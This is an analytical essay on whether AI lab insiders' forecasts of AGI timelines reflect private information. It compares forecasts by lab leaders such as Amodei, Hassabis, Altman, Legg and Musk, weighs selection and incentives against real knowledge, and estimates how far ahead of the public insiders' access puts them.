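Selection can produce the same result. Suppose the public's priors run from 3 years to 100, and only people who expect AGI within 10 years apply to work at a lab. The new employees' forecasts will range from 3 to 10 years before they have seen any private information. Their opinions may then grow more alike for reasons unrelated to that information. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers inside and outside the labs for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the answers suggested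 that researchers with the same kind of employer tend to think alike. In the model, this would mean that colleagues share a reading, b, which could be wrong. The spread would also look smaller than it is if employees repeated their chief executive's date in public regardless of what they believed.

Other problems make insiders seem further apart. One is that they may have different targets in mind, as Amodei and Hassabis did. Insiders at rival labs may also know different secrets, and this can widen the spread even when the secrets are good ones. Barron and colleagues' model includes a formula for this effect. Suppose everyone starts with the same information, of precision h, and each person then gets a separate private signal of precision r. The expected variance between their forecasts is

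r/(h + r)²

With no private signals, r is 0 and everyone gives the same forecast. As the signals improve, the forecasts spread out until r equals h, then converge. If r and h are both 4, a typical forecast is a factor of about 1.8 from the average, even though each person's own uncertainty has fallen from a factor of 3.2 to about 2.3. The typical distance falls to a factor of 1.4 only when the signals are much better, with r at 36. Disagreement between rival labs could therefore mean that each knows something useful.

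This may well describe the real labs. Buck thinks that relatively little information has been widely known across the frontier companies without also being public. Comparing colleagues at a single company partly avoids the problem, but colleagues are also the most likely to have picked up one another's opinions. Ideally, researchers would measure the spread both within and between companies.

They would also need many more people than they usually get. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, seven of whom then worked at a frontier company. If seven forecasts were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the measured one. Insiders' forecasts could therefore appear half as spread out as outsiders' by chance. People who agree to an interview aren't a random sample, so the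 real uncertainty is greater.

### Do insiders as a group differ from outsiders?

A secret known throughout the labs might not change the spread much, but it would move all the insiders' forecasts in the same direction. Suppose insiders and outsiders would both expect AGI in 20 years, on average, from public information alone. The insiders also have private evidence that suggests 5 years, and they give it a weight of 0.5. Their average then falls to 10 years, which is halfway between 5 and 20 on the logarithmic scale.

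However, the two averages will differ only if the private evidence is surprising. If it had also suggested 20 years, the insiders would have kept the same forecast, although with good reason to be more confident in it. So researchers can't conclude that the labs' information is worthless just because insiders and outsiders give the same average date. Private information could also change individual insiders' forecasts without changing their average, if one lab has good news and another has bad news.

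If the averages do differ, selection is again an obvious alternative explanation. Insiders who expect AGI in 10 years may have held that view before they joined a lab. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about AI research in general and tries to estimate how large the bias is.

In an old collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median among other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats this gap as a probable upper limit on the bias between the two groups, since other factors could contribute to it. It concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. If the gap wasn't due to bias, the AGI researchers may have known something that the others didn't.

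Field and colleagues' interviews are ambiguous in the same way. A former lab researcher said that people inside had seen one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. That sounds like learning from evidence, though much of the evidence would have become public within months. Lab researchers also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. All of these explanations predict that insiders will give earlier dates than academics. Anonymous interviews make deliberate exaggeration less likely, because a researcher gains little from hyping their employer when nobody can identify either of them, but they don't correct for believers being more likely to join labs.

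Researchers could separate selection from learning by asking people for their forecasts before they join a lab and again a year later. Selection can't explain a change after someone joins. Their new colleagues' opinions could, so it would help to compare new employees who have access to the most secret projects with those who work in the same offices but don't. Everyone would need to answer the same question with the same definition of AGI, or the groups' forecasts might differ only because they mean different things by the term.

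### Are insiders more accurate?

Accuracy is the most direct test of whether private information is valuable, because insiders can pass it even if they disagree. But nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, so researchers have to use questions that resolve sooner, such as how well the best model will do on a benchmark next year, and hope that people who forecast these well also do well on longer-range questions.

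Even on these questions, selection can make insiders look better informed than they are. All forecasts of AI progress are scored against the same few years, so if progress happens to be fast, people who always expect fast progress will do well whether or not their access taught them anything. It would be fairer to compare insiders with outsiders who were equally optimistic to begin with. Shared opinion causes a related problem, because a hundred employees who make the same correct forecast for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

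Comparisons of accuracy also have to account for when each forecast was made. An insider who answered in June may be more accurate than an outsider who answered in January only because the insider had read five more months of news. Barron and colleagues note that most studies had found no significant differences in accuracy among earnings analysts, although one found some after adjusting for how recent the forecasts were. If differences are that hard to detect among analysts, whose forecasts can regularly be checked against companies' reported earnings, a few dozen questions about AI may not reveal any either.

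Insiders may not give their best forecasts in public, because an unusually precise answer could reveal a secret. Each lab also has its own secrets, so an OpenAI employee could be excellent at predicting OpenAI's next model but no better than a journalist at predicting Google's. Averaging her accuracy across both kinds of question would understate her knowledge of OpenAI and overstate her knowledge of Google. If a question is badly worded, forecasters on both sides may claim to have been right.

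### Months and decades

Insiders could pass all these tests for next year but fail them for 2040. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, explain why this happens with forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Growth and inflation tend to return to an average, so special knowledge of today's economy helps less the further ahead one forecasts. With estimates like theirs, less than a third of today's signal remains after 24 months. If exactly a third remained, the same rate of decay would leave about 87% after three months and 0.4% after ten years.

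Patton and Timmermann point out that comparing the spread of forecasts at several horizons can help separate differences in information from differences in priors or models, which the spread at a single horizon can't do. Differences in information matter most for near-term forecasts, while differences in priors matter most for long-term ones. Priors also tend to make the same people optimistic year after year, whereas a difference in private information should be more temporary. Persistent optimism is a less reliable sign of differing priors in AI, because staff at a lab that is always ahead would have a lasting information advantage.

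Private information about AI progress should be less useful for more distant forecasts, even though AI progress doesn't return to an average as inflation does. Staff can already measure what a finished model can do, but not what later research will produce. q is therefore high for a question about next month's release and low for a question about 2040, so w falls as the horizon lengthens.

Buck's median guess is that access to a frontier company's private information is about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He isn't very sure of the figure, and it isn't specifically about timelines. If it were roughly right for timelines too, an insider would already have most of the news that could settle a question resolving in three months, but on a question resolving in ten years, her lead would be about 2% of the wait.

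Suspicious bets on prediction markets fit this pattern. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. According to Gizmodo, the owners of 13 previously unused wallets, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser, bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. These trades are only suspected of using inside information, but OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction-market trading, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Both sets of bets were on launches only days away.

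Better short-term information may even make long-term forecasts worse. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, found that new kinds of data made stock analysts' short-term forecasts more informative and their long-term forecasts less informative. Their explanation is that the new data made short-term information more worthwhile to collect than long-term information. An AI researcher who spends every day on the next training run might have little time to think about what could slow progress in the 2030s, though nobody seems to have tested this.

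Some secrets do bear on the longer term. Buck says people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and Buck thinks knowing them would have been useful for predicting AI progress. An insider who saw AI starting to speed up AI research would also know something important about the following years. Buck expects that change to widen insiders' advantage.

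The distinction between months and decades also applies to forecasts of AGI. If AGI were a year away, the labs would probably already have models that came close to it, and their staff would be in a good position to notice. An insider who knows that her company has no such model can more or less rule out AGI there in the next few months, even if she has no idea whether it will come in 2032 or 2045. Private information should therefore be more useful for settling a dispute about next year than one about the 2030s, and Amodei's early forecast of one to two years is closer to the range where it could help.

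## What the leaders of AI labs have forecast

The leaders of the big labs seldom publish a full set of probabilities. They give dates on stage, in interviews and in posts, and the event they are predicting often changes from one occasion to the next. The exchange between Amodei and Hassabis at Davos is unusually helpful because both answered the same questions and gave reasons.

### The exchange at Davos

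Kahn reports that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He also said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. These predictions fit his guess that AI would be better than humans at everything in one to two years, as long as job losses lag a few years behind what AI can do.

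Amodei had given nearly the same answer a year earlier. In January 2025, he predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Counted from when he made them, both forecasts cover January 2027 to January 2028, so a year of watching Anthropic's unreleased models doesn't seem to have changed his mind. He has also made a much weaker claim, quoted in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

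Hassabis gave even odds of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. In a later talk that week, he said the field might need one or two more breakthroughs. The missing pieces he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

Hassabis's longer range of five to ten years also came up in an interview at Davos with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Hassabis wanted a system that could produce a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art as Picasso did. He also wanted it to have physical skills, and gave the elite athletes walking around Davos as an example. This physical requirement might explain why his two forecasts differ. Even odds by 2030 could be his forecast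 for the mental abilities alone, and five to ten years his forecast for mental and physical abilities together, though he didn't say so.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can improve itself without people. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei expects models that are good at programming and AI research to help build their successors, which will be even better at building the next ones. Hassabis isn't sure this process could continue without humans. His doubts are about sciences such as chemistry and physics, where new ideas need slow experiments. He also thinks coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one.

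An invented example shows how much the loop can change a forecast. Suppose AGI is six generations of models away and each generation takes a year to build, so AGI arrives in six years. If each model instead cuts the time needed to build the next by a third, the six generations take 1, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13 years, or about 2.7 years in total. Two people could agree exactly about how good today's models are and how far there is to go, and still differ by more than three years because only one of them expects each model to speed up the building of the next.

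Private information bears directly on this dispute, because Anthropic can measure how much its models speed up its own research and outsiders can't. But today's speed-up comes mostly from programming, so measuring it doesn't show what will happen when the remaining work is the kind Hassabis thinks is slow.

### What the other leaders have said

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given forecasts that are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if no model could do things humans can't by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). A few months later, as Kantrowitz described it to Hassabis, Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI had already "whooshed by". In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, which Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* calls the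 most aggressive timeline of any speaker there. In August he told Time magazine that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, as Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports. His earlier remark that AGI had already passed is consistent with this forecast only if he was using the word in two ways.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within the next couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In August Mark Chen, who runs research, put the figure at about 80%. Infobae points out that there is no agreed scale for measuring how close a company is to AGI, and the last fifth might take longer than the rest. OpenAI's research goals are more clearly defined. In October 2025 Sam Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that they were aiming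 for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, which Pachocki described as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has been the most careful about terms. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Under a test he has proposed, a system would have to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

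Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gives the earliest and firmest dates. He said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). On 31 August 2026 he posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (reproduced in Marcus, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026).

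Some leaders state an aim without a date. According to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, set a goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning powerful systems that stay within limits and mostly specialise. Kahn mentions that Mark Zuckerberg wants superintelligence at Meta, but gives no date.

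| When | Who | Milestone | Date or probability | Kind of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2 to 3 years | Range | Free Press Journal |
| Early 2025 | Amodei | AGI | 2026 | "As early as" | Barfield |
| Sept 2025 | Altman | Models that do things humans can't | By 2030 | Outer limit | Fortune |
| Oct 2025 | Altman, Pachocki | Fully automated AI researcher | 2028 | Goal | OpenAI livestream |
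| Dec 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Median | The Decoder |
| Dec 2025 | Legg | Full AGI | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI | Range | The Decoder |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Better than humans at everything | 1 to 2 years, "maybe a little longer" | Loose range | World Economic Forum |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 50% within the decade | Median | Kahn |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical ones | 5 to 10 years | Range | Marcus |
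| Jan 2026 | Musk | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, 2027 at the latest | Early date with an outer limit | NDTV |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | Smarter than all humanity together | 2030 or 2031 | Most likely date | NDTV |
| Feb 2026 | Altman | Early superintelligence | "A couple of years" | "May be", so close to "as early as" | Hindustan Times |
| Aug 2026 | Altman | A system he would consider AGI | End of 2026 | Firm date | Infobae |
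| Aug 2026 | Musk | Anything digital, at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Firm date | Marcus |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 2 to 3 years | Range | Free Press Journal |

Only two of the fifteen forecasts are medians, both from Google DeepMind. The others give a range or an early date, so comparing them requires guessing where in the range, or how long after the date, the speaker's median falls.

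### How the forecasts have moved

Hassabis first moved his AGI forecast later, then earlier. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". By the middle of that year he gave AGI perhaps a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He used the same range in December and again at Davos.

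Over the next nine months he brought the date forward. At the New Delhi summit in February he thought AGI possible within five years, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026). By May he was suggesting about 2030 or sooner, and soon afterwards he told a Stanford audience "2030 plus or minus a year". In October he told WSJ Magazine that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The magazine gave his previous estimate as three to five years, which doesn't match what he said at Davos. Free Press Journal calls the exact path of his revisions disputed.

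The midpoints of the two men's ranges give a rough measure of how far apart they have been.

| When | Amodei's range | Hassabis's range | Distance between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Jan 2028 to Jan 2030 | 1.5 years |
| January 2026 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Jan 2031 to Jan 2036 | 6 years |
| October 2026 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 (assumed unchanged) | Oct 2028 to Oct 2029 | 1.75 years |

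The gap has narrowed by about 70% since Davos, and all of the narrowing comes from Hassabis. The narrowing would be smaller, from about three years to 1.75, if we started from his forecast of even odds by 2030. The change is also smaller on the logarithmic scale from the previous section. Hassabis's expected wait was five times as long as Amodei's at Davos and still more than three times as long in October, because Amodei's date had come closer too.

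The two men's forecasts were slightly closer together in January 2025 than in October 2026. Over the whole period, Hassabis's forecast seems to have moved away from the other man's for a while and then back. Someone who heard only the Davos exchange and the October interview would instead think that new evidence was bringing the insiders together.

Hassabis may not think his forecast has changed much. On a podcast in April 2026, he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, linked this to Legg's 2010 prediction that it would take 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said. If his real median has been about 2030 since 2010, most of the movement in his public dates is noise from different interviewers and wordings. That would fit poorly with his October remark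 about updating, but people often describe their past forecasts as steadier than they were.

Legg's own number has been remarkably steady. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports that he publicly gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 at the end of 2011, and that he repeated it in October 2023. He was giving the same odds in December 2025. He traces his interest to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that he read in 2001, which persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. So the forecast is older than language models, and fourteen years of access to one of the world's best AI labs didn't change it. (The milestone may have changed. If "human-level" meant more to him in 2011 than "minimal AGI" did in 2025, he has quietly moved later.)

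Legg's forecast came from his prior rather than his private information, so someone outside the labs who had read the same book and found it equally convincing could have arrived at the same date. Legg may still have learned from what he saw. If AI progressed about as fast as he expected, the evidence should have made him more confident without changing the date.

The timing of the revisions could help show what caused them. If private information were driving them, leaders should change their dates before the public sees the evidence. Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In May, after Google's developer conference, he called today's agents a practice run for AGI. Customers could already use agents by then, so he was citing public evidence. But Google's staff will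 have used the company's own agents before the launch, and an executive at a public company may well wait until a product is out before saying that it changed his timeline, so his public forecasts could lag his beliefs by months.

OpenAI's leaders have been more willing to speak before a release. Brockman made his forecast when the company had reportedly just finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, which he said was the product of about two years of research. Altman tied his AGI date to a new generation of models called Astra. Time's reporter watched 16 Astra agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof. These are the clearest cases of leaders drawing on models the public couldn't yet use. But Brockman's 70 to 80% and Chen's 80% are nearly the same, so a new generation of models made little difference on the scale OpenAI's own leaders were using.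 Altman's superintelligence forecast in February relied on evidence he willingly described to journalists, such as a model's claimed score of seven out of ten on research-level mathematics problems that had no published proof.

### Forecasts of the same thing

The forecasts look considerably different once they are sorted by what they predict, because the leaders use the same word to mean different things and sometimes use different words for the same thing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but his definition is among the least demanding. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

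Amodei's "powerful AI" may be at least as advanced as Hassabis's AGI, although it sounds more modest. According to Excélsior's *Dario Amodei y su inquietante predicción para la IA en 2027*, it outdoes Nobel Prize winners, works alone for weeks and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Altman said that superintelligence would at some point outdo the best scientists at research and the chief executives of many companies at their jobs. The three leaders therefore seem to be describing roughly the same achievement.

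| Standard | Who, and their term for it | Latest date given |
|---|---|---|
| Most people's cognitive work | Altman, "AGI" | End of 2026 |
| | Brockman, "AGI" | About 2028 |
| | Legg, "minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| The best people's cognitive work | Amodei, "powerful AI" | 2027 |
| | Musk, "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
| | Altman, early "superintelligence" | About 2028 |
| | Hassabis, "AGI" | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
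| | Legg, "full AGI" | About 2031 to 2034 |
| All of humanity together | Musk | 2030 or 2031 |

(Altman's AGI is in the top group because OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.)

The dates for work that most people can do are within about two years of each other. The dates for work at the level of the best people range from 2027 to 2034, but Legg's forecast is from December 2025, and he may have changed it since. The other four are also within about two years of each other. The table makes the leaders look more certain than they are, because Amodei's and Altman's dates are closer to "as early as" dates than to medians. Their medians could be much later and further apart.

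Different definitions can't explain the gap at Davos either. A system smarter than a Nobel laureate in physics and many times faster should have a fair chance of passing what Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 has to come up with general relativity. If Amodei expected a system that capable by early 2028 and Hassabis thought AI was still "nowhere near" it, they disagreed about the same achievement. Robotics accounts for some of the difference, but almost all the abilities Hassabis listed as missing were cognitive.

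Legg and Hassabis are easier to compare because in December 2025 they worked at the same company and had the same high standard for AGI in mind. Legg forecast full AGI in about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis forecast AGI in five to ten years, which meant between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. The midpoints are about a year apart. Shared private information could explain this, but so could the fact that they founded the company together and that Hassabis still cites Legg's prediction from 2010.

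### Reasons to shade a forecast

All these people have a stake in what the public believes about when AGI will arrive. Barfield notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, the German academic, says companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". OpenAI has the most obvious need for investors to expect AGI soon. According to Salkunrakentaja, the company itself projects losses of about $14 billion for 2026 alone, and a forecast cited by Deutsche Bank has it losing as much as $143 billion in total before it makes a profit. Investors who expected AGI in 2045 would find it hard to finance such losses. Early dates probably help with hiring as well, since ambitious researchers would rather join a lab that is about to succeed.

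Hassabis's incentives are different, because Google can pay for his research from its other businesses. At Davos he said AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term" or something used for commercial gain, which was plainly aimed at Altman. But caution can also serve a company. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's account of the three men, in which Hassabis was deeply sceptical of the scaling laws that gave Altman and Amodei their early lead. The head of a lab that is behind on language models has a reason to say they won't be enough. However, Hassabis doubted scaling before his rivals succeeded with it, and he might go on doubting it whatever that did for his company's reputation.

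Leaders also use forecasts to influence governments. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He was talking about tone rather than dates, but he was still admitting that his public statements do more than report his beliefs. Amodei used his January essay to argue for export controls on chips and for transparency rules, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* describes. Such measures seem more pressing if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. The press strengthens the effect by dropping his qualifications. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but Excélsior reported that AI would surpass the human brain in 2027.

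Some of what lab leaders say seems to go against their interests, since if they wanted only to sell, they could promise AGI soon and leave out the danger. In September 2026 Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, both warned of what self-improving AI might do within months, according to Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (2026). Two days later Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves.

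Kersting argues that the danger is part of the sales pitch. In his caricature, the companies say the technology is so dangerous that only they can operate it, "but then you're dependent on me". The companies' conduct gives this some support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. A warning is weak evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. But VandeHei's summary offers another explanation. In it, Amodei compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. Someone who sincerely believes that a dangerous technology is coming, and that he must build it before reckless people do, would also warn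 about it while building it as fast as he could. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as advertising because he no longer worked for the company, although people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff.

Incentives also explain why a forecast is early better than they explain why it changes or stays the same. Legg gave the same odds when he was co-founder of a small start-up, when he worked for one of the richest companies in the world, and when that company was racing OpenAI, though his incentives must have changed a great deal over those years. When Hassabis shortened his timeline in October, he argued in the same interview that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and a later date would have suited that argument better.

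### Forecasts that have come due

Few of the leaders' forecasts are both precise and old enough to check. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus, a committed critic who has offered to bet Musk a million dollars, judged that it didn't. Musk's own later forecast supports that judgement, since in January 2026 he was predicting the same milestone for the end of that year. In September, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. His date moved back by 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026. If a person's forecast moves back almost as fast as time passes, he is either learning very little from what he sees or not really reporting a forecast.

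Hassabis did better with a more cautious prediction. In January 2025 he didn't think any lab would reach AGI that year, and by his definition none did. But his prediction wasn't very informative, since nearly every sceptic outside the labs would have said the same.

OpenAI's target of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 is more interesting because it was ambitious and had a date. Altman and Pachocki set it about eleven months ahead for their own company's work, and private information should help most with forecasts of that sort. But the target is a poor test of their foresight because they also controlled the budget and could decide what counted as intern-level. A company that hits its own target shows that it can plan, which is a different skill from predicting when a whole field will reach AGI.

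Several bolder forecasts fall due around the end of 2026. Musk's early date for AI smarter than any human is the end of December, and the year Amodei gave for AI to replace the work of all software developers ends in January 2027. Altman promised a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December he was still describing OpenAI's next class of models in the future tense, as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Because his AGI forecast depends on what he himself considers AGI, his verdict will be weak evidence of its accuracy unless people who use a different definition agree with him.

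## How much insiders know, and how equal their access is

How much weight a lab leader's forecast deserves depends partly on how much more he can see than everyone else. Buck's estimate that inside access is worth about 2.5 months of foresight comes from a thought experiment that Buck and Anders published in May 2026. (Buck, whose surname is Shlegeris, drafted the post and Anders edited it, so the guesses are Buck's.)

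Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would know some number of months from now if he stayed where he is. He would prefer the job to a ball that showed him one day ahead, but would find a ball that showed him ten years ahead much more useful than the job. If his only aim were to learn things that help AI go well, he would be indifferent between the job and a ball that showed him 2.5 months ahead.

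The figure combines very different situations. The crystal ball would show Buck news from every company, while the job would give him only one company's secrets. Buck also already knows more inside information than most people, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and a few have told him things that sounded like leaks of important secrets. Someone who relied on newspapers would need a crystal ball that saw further to match the job. Buck says the lab staff he asked gave a similar median, but he would like someone to survey them properly.

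### What the 2.5 months consists of

Buck ranks safety work as most important, followed by the abilities of new models and then advances in algorithms. His example of safety work is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He says outsiders know very little about how the frontier companies do it. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views of the danger after seeing how their companies train models and deal with problems, while others told him it made little difference.

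His main examples of insiders knowing about models' abilities early are GPT-4 and o1. But he also points out that insiders still had some large surprises. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most American lab employees seem to have expected.

Advances in algorithms come last because Buck thinks few of them matter for safety. The Chinchilla scaling laws are one exception. OpenAI also knew early how much models improved when they learned by trial and error to reason step by step, the method behind o1. He believes its staff also learned well before others that merely scaling up a related method for training agents wouldn't produce massive gains.

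Someone forecasting AGI would probably rank these differently. Knowing how a company trains a model to be honest doesn't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive, but knowing the scaling laws and the limits of agent training does. An OpenAI employee who knew only about o1 had reason to expect AGI sooner, while a colleague who knew only about the disappointing agent training had reason to expect it later. For timelines, the 2.5 months could be too high because it includes a lot of safety information, or too low because Buck gave little weight to the secrets that matter most to forecasters.

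Buck doubts that the labs have many algorithmic secrets, mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind the labs' own. Open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data, so he would expect a wider gap if they also lacked important secrets. He accepts that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, makes the labs' lead in algorithms look smaller than it is.

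One commenter under the post couldn't reconcile this argument with their impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more information leaks between labs than from labs to open-source developers. They suggested that distillation might explain more than Buck allowed, that open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Another reply attributed the labs' lead mostly to computing power, which would not undermine Buck's conclusion.

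The same commenter raised a point that matters more for long-range forecasts. Years before a lab knows that a new approach will work, some of its researchers are thinking about it and trying it out, and most outsiders won't hear about it until it succeeds. Some of these ideas will fail, so knowing them doesn't give anyone a date for AGI. But an insider who knows of five promising approaches has a better basis for forecasting the 2030s than someone who has only seen the current model, and release dates don't measure that advantage.

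Being inside a lab can also make some things harder to see. Another commenter suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups they knew about as irrelevant. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI labs.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

The easiest part of the insiders' advantage to measure is the time between a company having a model and everyone else getting it.

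| Model | When the company had it | When the public got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished pretraining about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Voice Engine, which imitates voices | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| o1 | Early version by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Test results on 7 April 2026; only selected partners could use it | 6 weeks for the results |

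The Voice Engine dates come from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), which found only limited evidence because companies publish so little about their internal use of models. It puts GPT-4's delay at six months rather than seven, apparently because it counts from when OpenAI's staff could use the model, while Buck counts from the end of pretraining.

Buck thinks these delays have shortened since then because companies can no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months. The 2026 evidence mostly supports him. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for "weeks or months" before release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.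 According to a report on gentic.news, GPT-5.5 is Spud, the model that OpenAI had just finished pretraining when Brockman gave his AGI forecast, and Altman told staff to expect it within weeks. The report is a weak source, but if it is right, Brockman's information was only slightly ahead of the public's.

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview shows how much an insider can learn even from a short lead. Anthropic explains in its system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, that early signs in training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. The company then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that the model was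 about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. In March 2026, when Anthropic was already using the model, an outsider extrapolating that trend would have expected such a model around the end of the year.

The comparison slightly overstates what staff knew in February, because Epoch AI found the seven-month lead in a later, much stronger version than the one Anthropic's employees first received. Still, six weeks of calendar time amounted to several months of progress in one area. Buck likewise says of his own estimate that a two-month lead contains more information when AI is advancing faster.

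Anthropic is also unusually frank in the system card about how little its insiders could settle. It wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically, which is close to what Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about at Davos. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so staff had to rely on noisy trends and on colleagues' impressions, which Anthropic called "inherently subjective". The company concluded that the model's unusually large improvement had other causes and that the model couldn't yet produce two years of progress in one. But it was less confident in its overall judgement than it had been for any earlier model. Another lab leader who read the same test results and impressions might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

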